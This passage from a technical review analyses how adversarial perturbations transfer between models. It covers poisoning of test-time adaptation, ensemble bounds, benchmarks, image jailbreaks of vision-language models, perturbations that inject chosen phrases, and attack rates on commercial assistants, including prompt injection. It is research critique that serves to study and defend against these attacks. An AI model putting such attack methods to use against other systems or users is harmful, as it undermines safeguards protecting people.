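The average starts from the training data's mean, and the model estimates the variance the same way. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the current batch supplies only a fifth of the estimate. Park and colleagues found that this averaging reduced the success rate of Wu and colleagues' attack from 83.9% to 18.2% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding MedBN reduced it further, to 8.7%. However, the model also adapts more slowly when conditions change.

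Wu and colleagues instead mixed the batch statistics with fixed ones from the training data. On ImageNet-C, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.6 had little effect on accuracy. With adversarially trained models, this weighting limited the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images to about 20%. Using only the training statistics would prevent attacks through the batch statistics, but it removed most of the benefit of adaptation.

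Another defence, weight averaging, keeps a running average of the model's weights over many updates, so one bad update has less effect. When Nguyen and Nguyen tested CoTTA, an adaptation method that does this, their attack's success rate fell to about 13%. A simple change to the attacker's images raised it to about 41%, without any optimisation against CoTTA. CoTTA also restores some of the original weights at random, so weight averaging may not be the only reason for the initial drop.

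Su and colleagues see promise in weight averaging, random restoration of weights, altered copies of the inputs, and confidence thresholds, which exclude uncertain predictions from the update. The case for confidence thresholds is weaker, because Park and colleagues found that models tend to be confident about malicious images. In their test, malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack also succeeded at least 80% of the time on CIFAR-10-C against two adaptation methods that filter out uncertain images.

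*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) presents SAFER, a method that makes several altered copies of each image, applying at least one blur or similar smoothing step to each copy. It discards the copy that agrees least with the others and combines the predictions for the rest. SAFER made several adaptation methods more robust when some of the incoming images were adversarial examples prepared on another model. Those attacks were not optimised to change the labels of other users' images through the batch statistics, so it is uncertain how well SAFER would resist Nguyen and Nguyen's attack. SAFER also measures agreement across the whole batch, so one user's images can still influence how it combines the predictions for another's.

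### Designs without shared statistics

Some models avoid this problem by handling each image independently. An ordinary deployed network does this because its weights and statistics are fixed. Some adaptation methods do it too, such as MEMO, which adapts to several altered copies of a single image. Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than methods that use a whole batch, because one image provides less information about how conditions have changed.

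Many transformers use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within each image instead of across the batch, so other users' images cannot change these statistics. They can still affect the next prediction if the service updates the model's weights on everyone's images. For models without batch normalisation, Wu and colleagues' attack has to include this weight update in its calculation. Nguyen and Nguyen's procedure leaves the update out, and all five adaptation methods they tested adjust batch-normalisation layers, so their results do not show whether sampled batches would work against models without batch normalisation.

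## Transfer to models outside the sampled set

An attacker who perturbs a shared batch starts from the target model's initial weights. An attacker with no copy of the target can only optimise on other models and expect the result to carry over. That expectation has three premises:

1. The optimiser lowers the attacker's expected loss over the task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, as estimated on the models it samples.
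2. With enough sampled models, the improvement also holds for new draws from $p(\mathcal{T})$.
3. The target resembles a draw from $p(\mathcal{T})$.

MGAA's held-out step is meant to help the perturbation work on new models drawn from the pool. It cannot make the target model resemble one of those draws, because the held-out model comes from the same pool as the others.

### A bound for ensemble attacks

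Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat training a surrogate as drawing its weights at random from a distribution. Let $L_P(x)$ be the classifier's loss on an altered image, averaged over that whole distribution, and $L_E(x)$ the average over the attacker's $N$ surrogates. The attacker wants both to be high. If $x^*$ is the altered image with the highest $L_P$ within the budget, and $x$ is the one the attacker finds, the shortfall is

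$$L_P(x^*)-L_P(x)=\big[L_P(x^*)-L_E(x^*)\big]+\big[L_E(x^*)-L_E(x)\big]+\big[L_E(x)-L_P(x)\big].$$

The middle bracket depends on the optimiser and cannot be positive if $x$ is the best image for the surrogates. The outer two brackets depend on how well the surrogates represent the distribution. If the optimiser is perfect, as Yao and colleagues assume, the shortfall is at most twice the largest gap between $L_E$ and $L_P$.

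When any wrong label will do, it is fair to assume that an attack almost always succeeds on its surrogates, the models it is optimised on. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which covers more than 100 transfer attacks, a plain ensemble attack fooled its four convolutional surrogates at least 99.4% of the time. Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label, are harder. AdaEA, which adjusts the weight of each surrogate, produced the chosen label on those same four networks in 19.9%, 0.5%, 5.1% and 78.2% of cases. If those networks were also its surrogates in the targeted test, it usually failed on three of the four models it was optimised on, so overfitting cannot explain the failures.

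For the outer brackets, Yao and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-q$,

$$L_P(x^*)-L_P(x)\le 4R_N+\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H^{1/\alpha}}{q}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. $H$ measures how much the surrogates depend on one another, and equals 1 if they are independent. The proof needs this extra term because ordinary generalisation bounds assume independent training examples, whereas surrogates usually learn similar tasks from similar data.

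$R_N$ measures how well inputs can fool any given subset of the surrogates but not the rest. Each surrogate is randomly marked plus or minus, and the best input is the one that most raises the loss on the pluses while keeping it low on the minuses. $R_N$ is the best input's score, averaged over the random markings. If some input can always fool exactly the chosen subset, fooling all the surrogates is little evidence that an input will fool any other model. For simple fully connected networks, $R_N$ shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, and the constant grows with the size of the networks' weights. The bound therefore supports using many surrogates with little dependence between them and, where overfitting is a problem, simpler networks.

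The bound gives no useful guarantee for the pool sizes that attackers use. For a loss between 0 and 1, independent surrogates, $q=0.05$ and the most favourable $\alpha$, the square root is about $\sqrt{91/N}$. With ten surrogates this is 3.0, which is uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed 1. Even before $R_N$ is added, the square root falls below 1 only at 92 surrogates and reaches 0.1 only at a little over 9,000.

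A perturbation can have a small shortfall and still be a weak attack, because a small shortfall means only that no other perturbation within the budget would do much better on average. For the two linear scorers $(4,1)$ and $(-4,1)$, the best shared perturbation has no shortfall, but it lowers each score by only 1, while a perturbation tailored to either scorer would lower its score by 4.12.

### More surrogates, and more varied ones

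In experiments, adding surrogates improves transfer even when there are fewer than the bound requires. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image collections and used up to 18 of them at once to attack a separate ResNet-18. On all three collections, attacks succeeded more often as the number of surrogates grew. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same trend on seven larger targets, with the attacker's loss falling exponentially as surrogates were added. With only a few surrogates, though, success varied widely depending on which ones the attacker chose.

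The case for variety is less straightforward. For a squared loss, the average over models splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]=(\bar f-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f),$$

where $\bar f$ is the models' average output. More disagreement between models raises the average loss, and Yao and colleagues take this as a reason to choose diverse surrogates. But a higher average loss can come from fewer successes. Suppose the correct label is 1 and a negative output is a mistake. If two models both output −2, the average loss is 9 and both are wrong. If they output 1 and −5, the average loss is 18 and only one is wrong. In the experiments the variance was also about ten times smaller than the loss, and on CIFAR-10 about a hundred times smaller when the pool was enlarged, so it contributed little directly. Variety probably matters more because it widens the set of models that the pool represents.

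The main theorem assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues argue that this assumption holds in many realistic cases and sketch an extension to different distributions. In the linear example, even if an attacker sampled a million scorers of the form $(c,1)$, the perturbation would still move the output of the scorer $(2,-1)$ in the wrong direction.

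### How much a few test models can show

Most papers support the claim of transfer with tests on a handful of models. Suppose $n$ test models really are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and let the success rate on each be a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average $\bar s$ is likely to stray from the true average $\mu$:

$$P\big(|\bar s-\mu|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

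Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. For six models, $t$ is 0.55, so at 95% confidence the true average is within about 55 percentage points of the measured one. An attack that averages 80% over six models could have a true average of 25%. The margin is 43 points for ten models and 35 for 15. Narrowing it to 10 points takes 185 models.

Testing more images doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the success rate on a model that hasn't been tested. It only narrows the estimate for each tested model, which the same formula puts within about 4 points at 1,000 images.

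Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a perturbation always works on some models and never on others. Real results are usually less extreme. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLTA succeeded between 45.7% and 96.6% of the time on seven normally trained networks other than its surrogate, with an average of 75.2%. A standard confidence interval for the average, based on that spread, is about 17 points either way. Comparing two attacks takes even fewer models. If the attacks were equally good, one or the other would win on all six independent test models only once in 32 times. Published tests are therefore better evidence that one attack beats another than that either will work on a particular unknown model.

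Both calculations assume independence, which test models lack. They mostly come from a few architectural families and learned from the same ImageNet photographs. If the results on any two models have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ models are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, ten models are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. A company's private model may also differ from all the public ones in the same direction. Adding more public models would not reduce that error.

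### Re-evaluations under common conditions

Li and colleagues released TA-Bench in 2023 and used it to test more than 30 attacks at a budget of 8/255. They used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate: five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer. They tuned each attack on separate images, measured it on the other nine networks, and then tested it on 15 more that were not used in the tuning.

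Several published methods lost their advantage when the base attack was strengthened with momentum and several random alterations. NAA, which suppresses the internal features that matter most to the surrogate, was the best method that worked with all ten surrogates when added to the plain iterated attack. It lowered the targets' average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%. The stronger base attack lowered accuracy to 42.42% on its own and 42.60% with NAA. FIA, another feature-based attack, had also beaten the plain attack, but adding it to the stronger one raised accuracy to 54.14%.

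Three other attacks compute several gradients per step on randomly altered images. Li and colleagues compared them with simple baselines that used the same alterations and number of gradients, and the baselines did slightly better. They concluded that altering the images and averaging the gradients may explain these attacks' success better than the mechanisms their inventors proposed. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, did not include MGAA or LLTA, but the same doubt applies to LLTA because it also combines random alterations with many gradients.

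Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that claims to outperform earlier attacks often failed once the earlier attacks were given the same knowledge of the target. They also object to comparing attacks at an equal number of iterations, since a real attacker has limited time and can run more iterations of a faster attack.

The 2026 benchmark includes meta-learning attacks. Wang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and usually ten iterations, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. They tested on eight normally trained networks and five defences, including an adversarially trained network and filters that clean the image first. The averages below exclude the surrogate, which their published averages include.

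| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Meta-surrogate (Qin and colleagues) | 80.4% | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| CMF | 79.7% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| LLTA | 91.8% | 62.7% | 54.4% |
| DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

The meta-surrogate method uses its own surrogate, so its row is less comparable with the others. CMF has a trial step and a test step, as LLTA does, and mixes the features of different images in both. DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients point away from what real images of a category look like.

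LLTA ranked third of the 17 attacks that modify a non-transformer surrogate, well ahead of the momentum attack and well behind DRA. OPS had the highest average of any untargeted attack in the benchmark. It accumulates gradients over random transformations and perturbations. This is close to plain averaging over sampled tasks and has no held-out step.

That does not settle whether averaging is better than a held-out test. The attacks had the same budget and mostly the same number of iterations, but some compute many more gradients per iteration. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories and recommend that future studies report how much computation attacks use. They did not test MGAA, or any meta-learning attack with targeted goals, where MGAA's reported gains were largest.

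The benchmark also reversed one ensemble result. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* reported that its combined search for flatness and agreement beat its competitors. Using four convolutional surrogates, Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate on the four transformers of 39.7% for that attack and 54.4% for attacking the surrogates together without that search. The combined attack fooled each surrogate at least 87% of the time, so its lower success on the transformers was mainly due to poor transfer. This fits the original paper's finding that agreement among ResNets did not help against transformers.

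MBA, the best ensemble attack in the benchmark, retrains a surrogate once and then samples many slightly different sets of weights from the result. It also did best among the surrogate-training methods in TA-Bench when combined with the stronger base attack. Li and colleagues invented MBA themselves, so the later result is useful confirmation. MBA's results support sampling models, but the method averages over them and holds none out.

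### Images that jailbreak vision-language models

A vision-language model, unlike the classifiers in these benchmarks, takes an image and some text and writes an answer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 openly available such models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images to draw harmful answers to many different requests, an effect known as a jailbreak, and had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how harmful and useful the answers were.

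Every image that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised on a single model jailbroke that model, including for requests not used in the optimisation. None jailbroke an unrelated model, even one with the same vision network or language model. The researchers then optimised images on three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. The researchers describe transferable image jailbreaks as "extremely difficult to obtain".

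To find out how similar two models must be for an attack to transfer, researchers tested close relatives of the attacked model. An attacked model typically scored about 87.5% on the harmfulness scale.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
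| Same components, trained in two stages instead of one | – | no transfer |

An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target raised the target's score almost to the ceiling, except when the target was the two-stage model. Images optimised on eight unrelated models did not have this effect. The optimiser had succeeded on its sampled models in every experiment, so the failures came from the choice of models. Eight unrelated models may have been too few, or they may have been too unlike the targets. The study does not separate these explanations, and Schaeffer and colleagues have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

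They also do not claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated optimisation, and they did not test a held-out step like MGAA's.

### Why classifiers and language-generating models differ

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a large vocabulary has roughly $10^{100}$ possibilities, while their images had about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many options, an optimiser can jailbreak eight models at once by exploiting an unrelated quirk in each. In support of this, jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. In Yao and colleagues' terms, $R_N$ would be high.

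The number of possible perturbations cannot fully explain why jailbreak images transfer poorly, because attacks on classifiers also have a vast number to choose from and often transfer. At a budget of 8/255, a colour image 224 pixels square has about $10^{185{,}000}$ possible perturbations. The goals also differ, since most successful attacks on classifiers accept any wrong label, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of long answer. Perturbations such as LAMP's, for which any incorrect answer counts as a success, transferred to other vision-language models.

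Whether a perturbation transfers may also depend on where it is applied. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations added to an image's pixels transferred to other image classifiers, while those added to a network's internal values fooled that network but showed little or no transfer.

A perturbation to a model's internal activations can fail to transfer even between models that give every image the same score. Suppose model A turns an image into two internal numbers and reports the first as its score. Model B computes the same two numbers, but stores them in the opposite order and reports the second. Their scores always match, so any change to the pixels affects both scores equally. But subtracting 1 from the first internal number in each model lowers A's score by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

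In a vision-language model, the image reaches the language model through a vision network and a learned connector. The language model therefore receives an altered image as a change to internal numbers, whose meaning depends on how the connector was trained. This would explain why sharing a vision network was not enough for transfer. It also fits the failure on the two-stage model, whose connector is trained alone before the language model is trained with it. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the connection between the vision network and the language model is responsible. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* gives more direct support, finding that attacks on internal numbers can transfer between vision-language models if the representations that leave their connectors are sufficiently aligned.

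### One model, several instructions

A perturbation can fail to transfer between tasks even when the model stays the same. Some vision-language models perform different tasks depending on the instruction, and an attacker may not know which instruction will come with the image. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,000 photographs to measure whether an attack works across tasks. The attack has to make one object pass for another, such as a cat for a dog, in four tasks: captioning the image, detecting objects, naming what is in a marked region and locating a named object. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and the attacker has full access to the model.

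The CRAFT attack moves the model's internal features for the object towards the text features of the wrong category. It succeeded on all four tasks at once for 28.6% of the photographs on OFA, 47.1% on Florence-2 and 48.5% on UnifiedIO-2. On Florence-2, its success rates on the individual tasks ranged from 56.5% to 84.9%. If success on each task were independent of the others, CRAFT would have succeeded on all four for only 24% of the photographs. The actual 47.1% is about twice that, which suggests that the tasks rely on some of the same internal features.

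Perturbations optimised for a single task transferred less well to other tasks. On Florence-2, a perturbation tuned to captions changed the caption in 93.5% of cases but the detected object in only 24.1%, and it succeeded on all four tasks for 21.3% of the photographs. One tuned to naming a marked region succeeded on all four for 42.0%. The choice of sampled task therefore mattered a good deal even with the weights fixed. Zhao and colleagues did not test transfer to unseen models, so these figures don't show how well an attacker without the weights would do.

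### When transfer is likely to fail

A difference in architecture between the surrogate and the target is the clearest sign that an attack will transfer poorly. Every attack in the table from the 2026 benchmark did worse on transformers than on convolutional networks, and the gap was widest for the meta-surrogate. The contrast is sharper in TA-Bench, where GAPF, a generator trained against a ResNet-152, left VGG-19 with 6.2% accuracy but ViT-B with 85.8%.

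Broad labels such as "convolutional" are only a rough guide to the distance between models. In another TA-Bench experiment, perturbations generated on ResNet-50 left VGG-19 with 2.7% accuracy and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, with 28.5%. Transfer also depends on direction. The same attack left transformers with 37% to 48% accuracy when generated on ResNet-50, but left convolutional networks with only 28% to 37% when generated on ViT-B. Training matters as well, since Li and colleagues found that ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B differed considerably as surrogates despite sharing an architecture.

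The raw success rates understate how much adversarial training hinders transfer. LLTA scored 47.7% on the adversarially trained network in the 2026 benchmark. But Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, and every untargeted attack scored at least 38% on that network, even those that barely transferred to any other. The network probably misclassifies more than a third of the photographs without any attack, so LLTA may have added only about ten percentage points. DRA scored 70.8%, so it added far more.

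Attacks are much more likely to fail when they aim for a specific label. L2T, the best targeted attack in the benchmark, searches for the most useful combination of image transformations at each step. It produced the chosen label on 41.5% to 93.6% of images across seven unseen normally trained networks, but on 0.2% for the adversarially trained one and under 3% for three of the other four defences. OPS showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 36% to 49% of images against those same four defended models and on only 13% to 34% against the normally trained ones. Wang and colleagues do not explain this result.

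With a smaller budget, the surrogate has to match the target more closely. In a linear model, the shift in the target's score is proportional to both the budget and the perturbation's alignment with the target's weights, so an attacker with half the budget needs twice the alignment for the same shift. TA-Bench used a budget of 8/255 but did not test meta-learning attacks, and the 2026 benchmark tested them only at 16/255, so their ranking at smaller budgets is still unknown. A large budget does not ensure transfer to a dissimilar target. Schaeffer and colleagues let every pixel take any value, but their images still failed on unrelated models.

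## Transfer to commercial services

In the benchmarks described so far, researchers ran the target model on their own computers. A commercial service surrounds its model with other software, and a customer sees only the response of the whole system:

$$r = h\big(f_v(g(x+\delta))\big).$$

Here $g$ is whatever the service does to an upload before the model receives it, $f_v$ is the version of the model running at that moment, and $h$ turns the model's output into the response $r$. In a typical laboratory test, the researchers know $g$, the model doesn't change, and $h$ selects the most probable label.

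### What a service adds to a model

Preprocessing can remove part of a perturbation before the image reaches the model. When Liu and Lao tested BLIP-2, for example, their software halved each image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels into one. A perturbation that adds 16 to all four pixels survives in full, whereas one that adds 16 to two and subtracts 16 from the other two cancels out. Resizing and cropping made little difference to the classifiers in TA-Bench, but a commercial service may also compress or clean uploaded images, and its customers cannot check whether it does.

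Image-labelling services usually return several labels with confidence scores, so there may be no single answer to call right or wrong. Fang and colleagues counted an attack on Google Cloud Vision as a success whenever the original top label disappeared, a rule under which a change from "dog" to "Labrador" would count.

Filters cause a different problem, because a refusal is neither a right answer nor a wrong one. A refusal counts as a success if any answer except the correct one will do, even though the attacker has only set off the filter, but as a failure if the attacker needs a chosen answer, even if the perturbation fooled the model behind the filter. Filters can also change a measured rate considerably. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the attack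 succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A provider can also replace or retrain the model without telling its customers. If this happens after a tester submits the clean images but before the altered ones, the new model's different answers look like an effect of the perturbation. A model's settings can affect results too. Cisco found that text attacks spread over several messages succeeded about 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. Services that train a model on a customer's images, such as those in the AutoML and Replicate tests, can also change their training recipe.

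### Four cloud vision platforms in 2022

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested perturbations on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings and altered the same 200 photographs of objects under each, which gave 36,000 images. They did the same with photographs of faces, which three of the platforms sorted by gender.

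The object images were hard to score because the platforms returned several labels for each image, and these labels did not match the ten ImageNet categories that the surrogates used. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%, so scoring only the top label would count a correct response as an error.

To match the labels, Mao and colleagues read each platform's responses to the original photographs and listed the labels that were acceptable for each category $c$. Call this list $M_c$. They also ignored labels with a confidence below a threshold $\sigma$, which they set at 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, because the last two give low scores to many of their labels. A response $P$ matches category $c$ if

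$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P:\quad l\in M_c\ \text{ and }\ s>\sigma,$$

where $l$ is a label and $s$ its confidence. The misclassification rate is the share of altered images whose response no longer matches the original category. The matching rate is the share whose response matches the wrong category that the surrogate chose. One image can count towards the matching rate without counting towards the misclassification rate, since a platform may return both the right label and the wrong one.

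The lists introduce some bias. The misclassification rate comes out too high if $M_c$ leaves out an acceptable label, and too low if it includes a label that is too broad, such as "sports" for a baseball. The definition also doesn't subtract the mistakes a platform makes on unaltered photographs.

The first two columns of numbers below are averages over all attacks made with ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a test with random noise.

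| Platform | Misclassification | Matching | Misclassification with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Mao and colleagues made the noise by moving every pixel value up or down at random by a tenth of its range. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns per photograph and stopped if one fooled the surrogate. They used no gradients to make the noise, yet it did better on every platform than the average attack.

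The total size of a perturbation seems to explain much of this. Across the attacks, the misclassification rate correlated above 0.8 with the perturbation's Euclidean size, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel. Noise that changes every pixel by the maximum allowed has the greatest Euclidean size possible under that limit. The one-step attack's misclassification rate was about 7 points higher than the iterated attack's, and part of that advantage may also come from size, as Dong and colleagues' results suggested.

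Other findings contradicted simple rules for choosing a surrogate. No architecture was consistently best, and a 16-layer VGG network worked better than versions with 11, 13 or 19 layers. Pretrained surrogates lowered the misclassification rate by about two points but raised the matching rate by about as much. Both rates should have risen if similarity to the target were a single quantity that pretraining increased.

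Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the platforms by these results, which depend on the ten categories and the hand-made lists. The services have had four years to change since then, so the rates describe them only as they were when tested, but the scoring problems remain.

### One perturbation for any photograph

Services built on multimodal language models answer in sentences rather than choosing from a list of labels, so testing an attack on them requires judging whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Lu and colleagues, whose study also appeared as *Make Anything Match Your Target*, tested their universal perturbations on three such models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

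The program uses Reptile to learn a starting point for the perturbation across target pictures. Each task pairs one target picture with a few randomly drawn photographs. The perturbation should make the surrogates, which are public image encoders, represent those photographs similarly to the target.

The study used 100 target pictures. For each target, the researchers optimised the perturbation on 20 photographs with a budget of 16/255 and tested it on 30 others. The commercial model under attack described both the target picture and the altered photograph. As before, the attack counted as a success if a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3. The table shows success on the new photographs, with and without the learned starting point.

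| Epochs | GPT-4o, with / without | Gemini 2.0, with / without | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.7% / 25.0% | 49.0% / 22.0% | 11.8% / 4.3% |
| 100 | 56.3% / 42.3% | 53.3% / 39.0% | 12.5% / 9.3% |
| 200 | 59.7% / 48.0% | 56.7% / 44.0% | 11.7% / 9.7% |
| 300 | 61.7% / 52.0% | 56.7% / 49.0% | 15.0% / 10.0% |

The paper's main results give 15.9% for Claude instead of 15.0%. Both figures are low, but perturbations that earlier methods tuned to other photographs scored only 3% to 5% on Claude, so the effect is probably real.

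The perturbations worked much better on the photographs used to optimise them than on new ones. After 100 epochs with the learned start, success on GPT-4o was 83.0% on the optimisation photographs and 56.3% on new ones. After 300 epochs the rates were 85.5% and 61.7%, so the gap narrowed slightly with longer optimisation. At 300 epochs, the learned start raised success by 5.0 points on the optimisation photographs and 9.7 points on new ones, so it seems to help the perturbations generalise as well as saving time.

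Learning the start also takes computation, which the table leaves out. Under the published settings, this took 10,000 passes over a task's photographs, or 100 for each of the 100 targets. A fairer comparison is 200 epochs with the learned start against 300 without it. The learned start still does better on GPT-4o (59.7% against 52.0%) and Gemini (56.7% against 49.0%), but on Claude the margin is under two points. This is better evidence for meta-learning than most of the attacks on classifiers provide, though an attacker with only a few targets would need far more computation per target.

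Two details weaken the result. The published algorithm draws the targets for learning the starting point and for the final test from the same pool, so the starting point may have been trained on the pictures used to test it. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. All 24 success rates for the optimisation photographs in the comparison are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 photographs. With 2,000, most would fall between those multiples. Two hundred photographs would mean ten targets, and all the photographs for a given target share one perturbation.

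An ordinary universal perturbation reached 38.0% on GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues raised this to 52.0% by comparing the altered photograph with several crops of the target and concentrating on the parts that could plausibly be made to match. The learned start raised it further, but by less than these changes did.

### Perturbations for a single photograph, and newer models

Attackers who can compute a new perturbation for every photograph succeed much more often. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that many transferred perturbations fail on commercial models because they resemble uniform noise and carry no clear meaning, so the model ignores or misreads them. Their method, M-Attack, puts more recognisable detail from the target into the perturbation. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, it succeeded against GPT-4o on 91.2% of the photographs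 it was tuned to, but only 3.4% of others.

How well an attack transfers depends on the task as well as the model. *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of up to 84.8% on GPT-4o and 47.1% on Claude 3.5 for attacks on image captioning with a budget of 8/255. For attacks on the models' reading of text in images, the rates were only 31% and 24%, even with twice the budget. Captioning results are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a service that reads invoices.

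GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all have successors, but newer models are not reliably harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack consistently beat earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

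Jia and colleagues' method also averages over sampled situations. At each step it changes the brightness and colour balance of the altered image at random and combines gradients from several image encoders. It has no held-out step. Because it makes a separate perturbation for each photograph, its results don't show how well a universal perturbation would work on the same models.

Most of these tests access the models through an API. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, some with reworded questions. In one example, all three described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. Because the examples were selected, they show that an attack can work on a consumer product, but not how often it does.

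### Disturbing an answer or choosing it

How successful an attack appears depends on which effect the researchers count. Liu and Lao scored disturbed and chosen answers separately in *VisInject*, and Lu and colleagues also used more than one measure. The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on new photographs and Liu and Lao's results for four open models.

| Study | What counts as a success | Rate |
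|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Similarity score above 0.3 | 61.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Description contains at least one of three keywords for the target | 52.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Description contains all three keywords | 9.9% |
| Liu and Lao | Wording differs clearly from the answer to the clean image | 66.4% |
| Liu and Lao | A language model judges the answer substantially different | 46.6% |
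| Liu and Lao | Answer contains anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
| Liu and Lao | Answer contains the phrase or a close variant | 0.030% |

Either study could truthfully report a success rate above 60% or below 10%. Lu and colleagues used a lenient similarity threshold. The average score on GPT-4o was 0.27, so even if every failure scored zero, the successes averaged only about 0.44. Many of them probably shared a theme with the target picture without describing it well.

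Most of the few related answers in *VisInject* also did not reproduce the chosen phrase. When a perturbation aimed at "tell me your card number" was applied to a scanned shipping bill, a model described a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. Liu and Lao found the highest rates on a bill and a screenshot of computer code, at 1.4% and 1.2%. The only two answers that reproduced the chosen phrase contained web addresses. An account number or an address fits more naturally into a description of a document than into a description of a dog photograph.

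The measure can also produce a false trend. Liu and Lao tested each perturbation on its own surrogates, which always included BLIP-2, a model that never changed an answer. BLIP-2 made up a smaller part of the test as surrogates were added, so the share of changed answers rose from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. Liu and Lao concluded that more surrogates disturb more models, but if every model except BLIP-2 always changed its answer, the shares would be one half, two thirds and three quarters, almost exactly the reported figures.

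Liu and Lao tested one commercial model, GPT-4o. When they uploaded an altered screenshot, it mentioned distortion, read the computer code correctly and did not produce the chosen web address. They kept no transcript. One failure is weak evidence, since an attack that worked 95% of the time would still fail once in 20 attempts. It also doesn't conflict with Lu and colleagues' 61.7% on the same model, because making GPT-4o print an exact address is much harder than making it describe something similar to a target picture. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a harder goal for their jailbreak images, which failed on unrelated open models.

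### What a service test should record

In a sound test, researchers record the date, the model's exact version and settings, and whether they sent the images through an API or a website. The exact version matters because a name such as "GPT-4o" covers several releases. Researchers often cannot tell when a model has been updated, but they can limit the effect on their comparison by sending clean, noisy and adversarial images in random order, so that an update affects all three groups. Sending the same clean images at the beginning and end of the test may also reveal an update.

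The sample size should count perturbations as well as photographs. With 100 independent photographs, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points. Thirty photographs that share one universal perturbation are not independent, because a poor perturbation can fail on all of them.

Repeated calls are necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They also change what a success rate means. If each call succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ calls is

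$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

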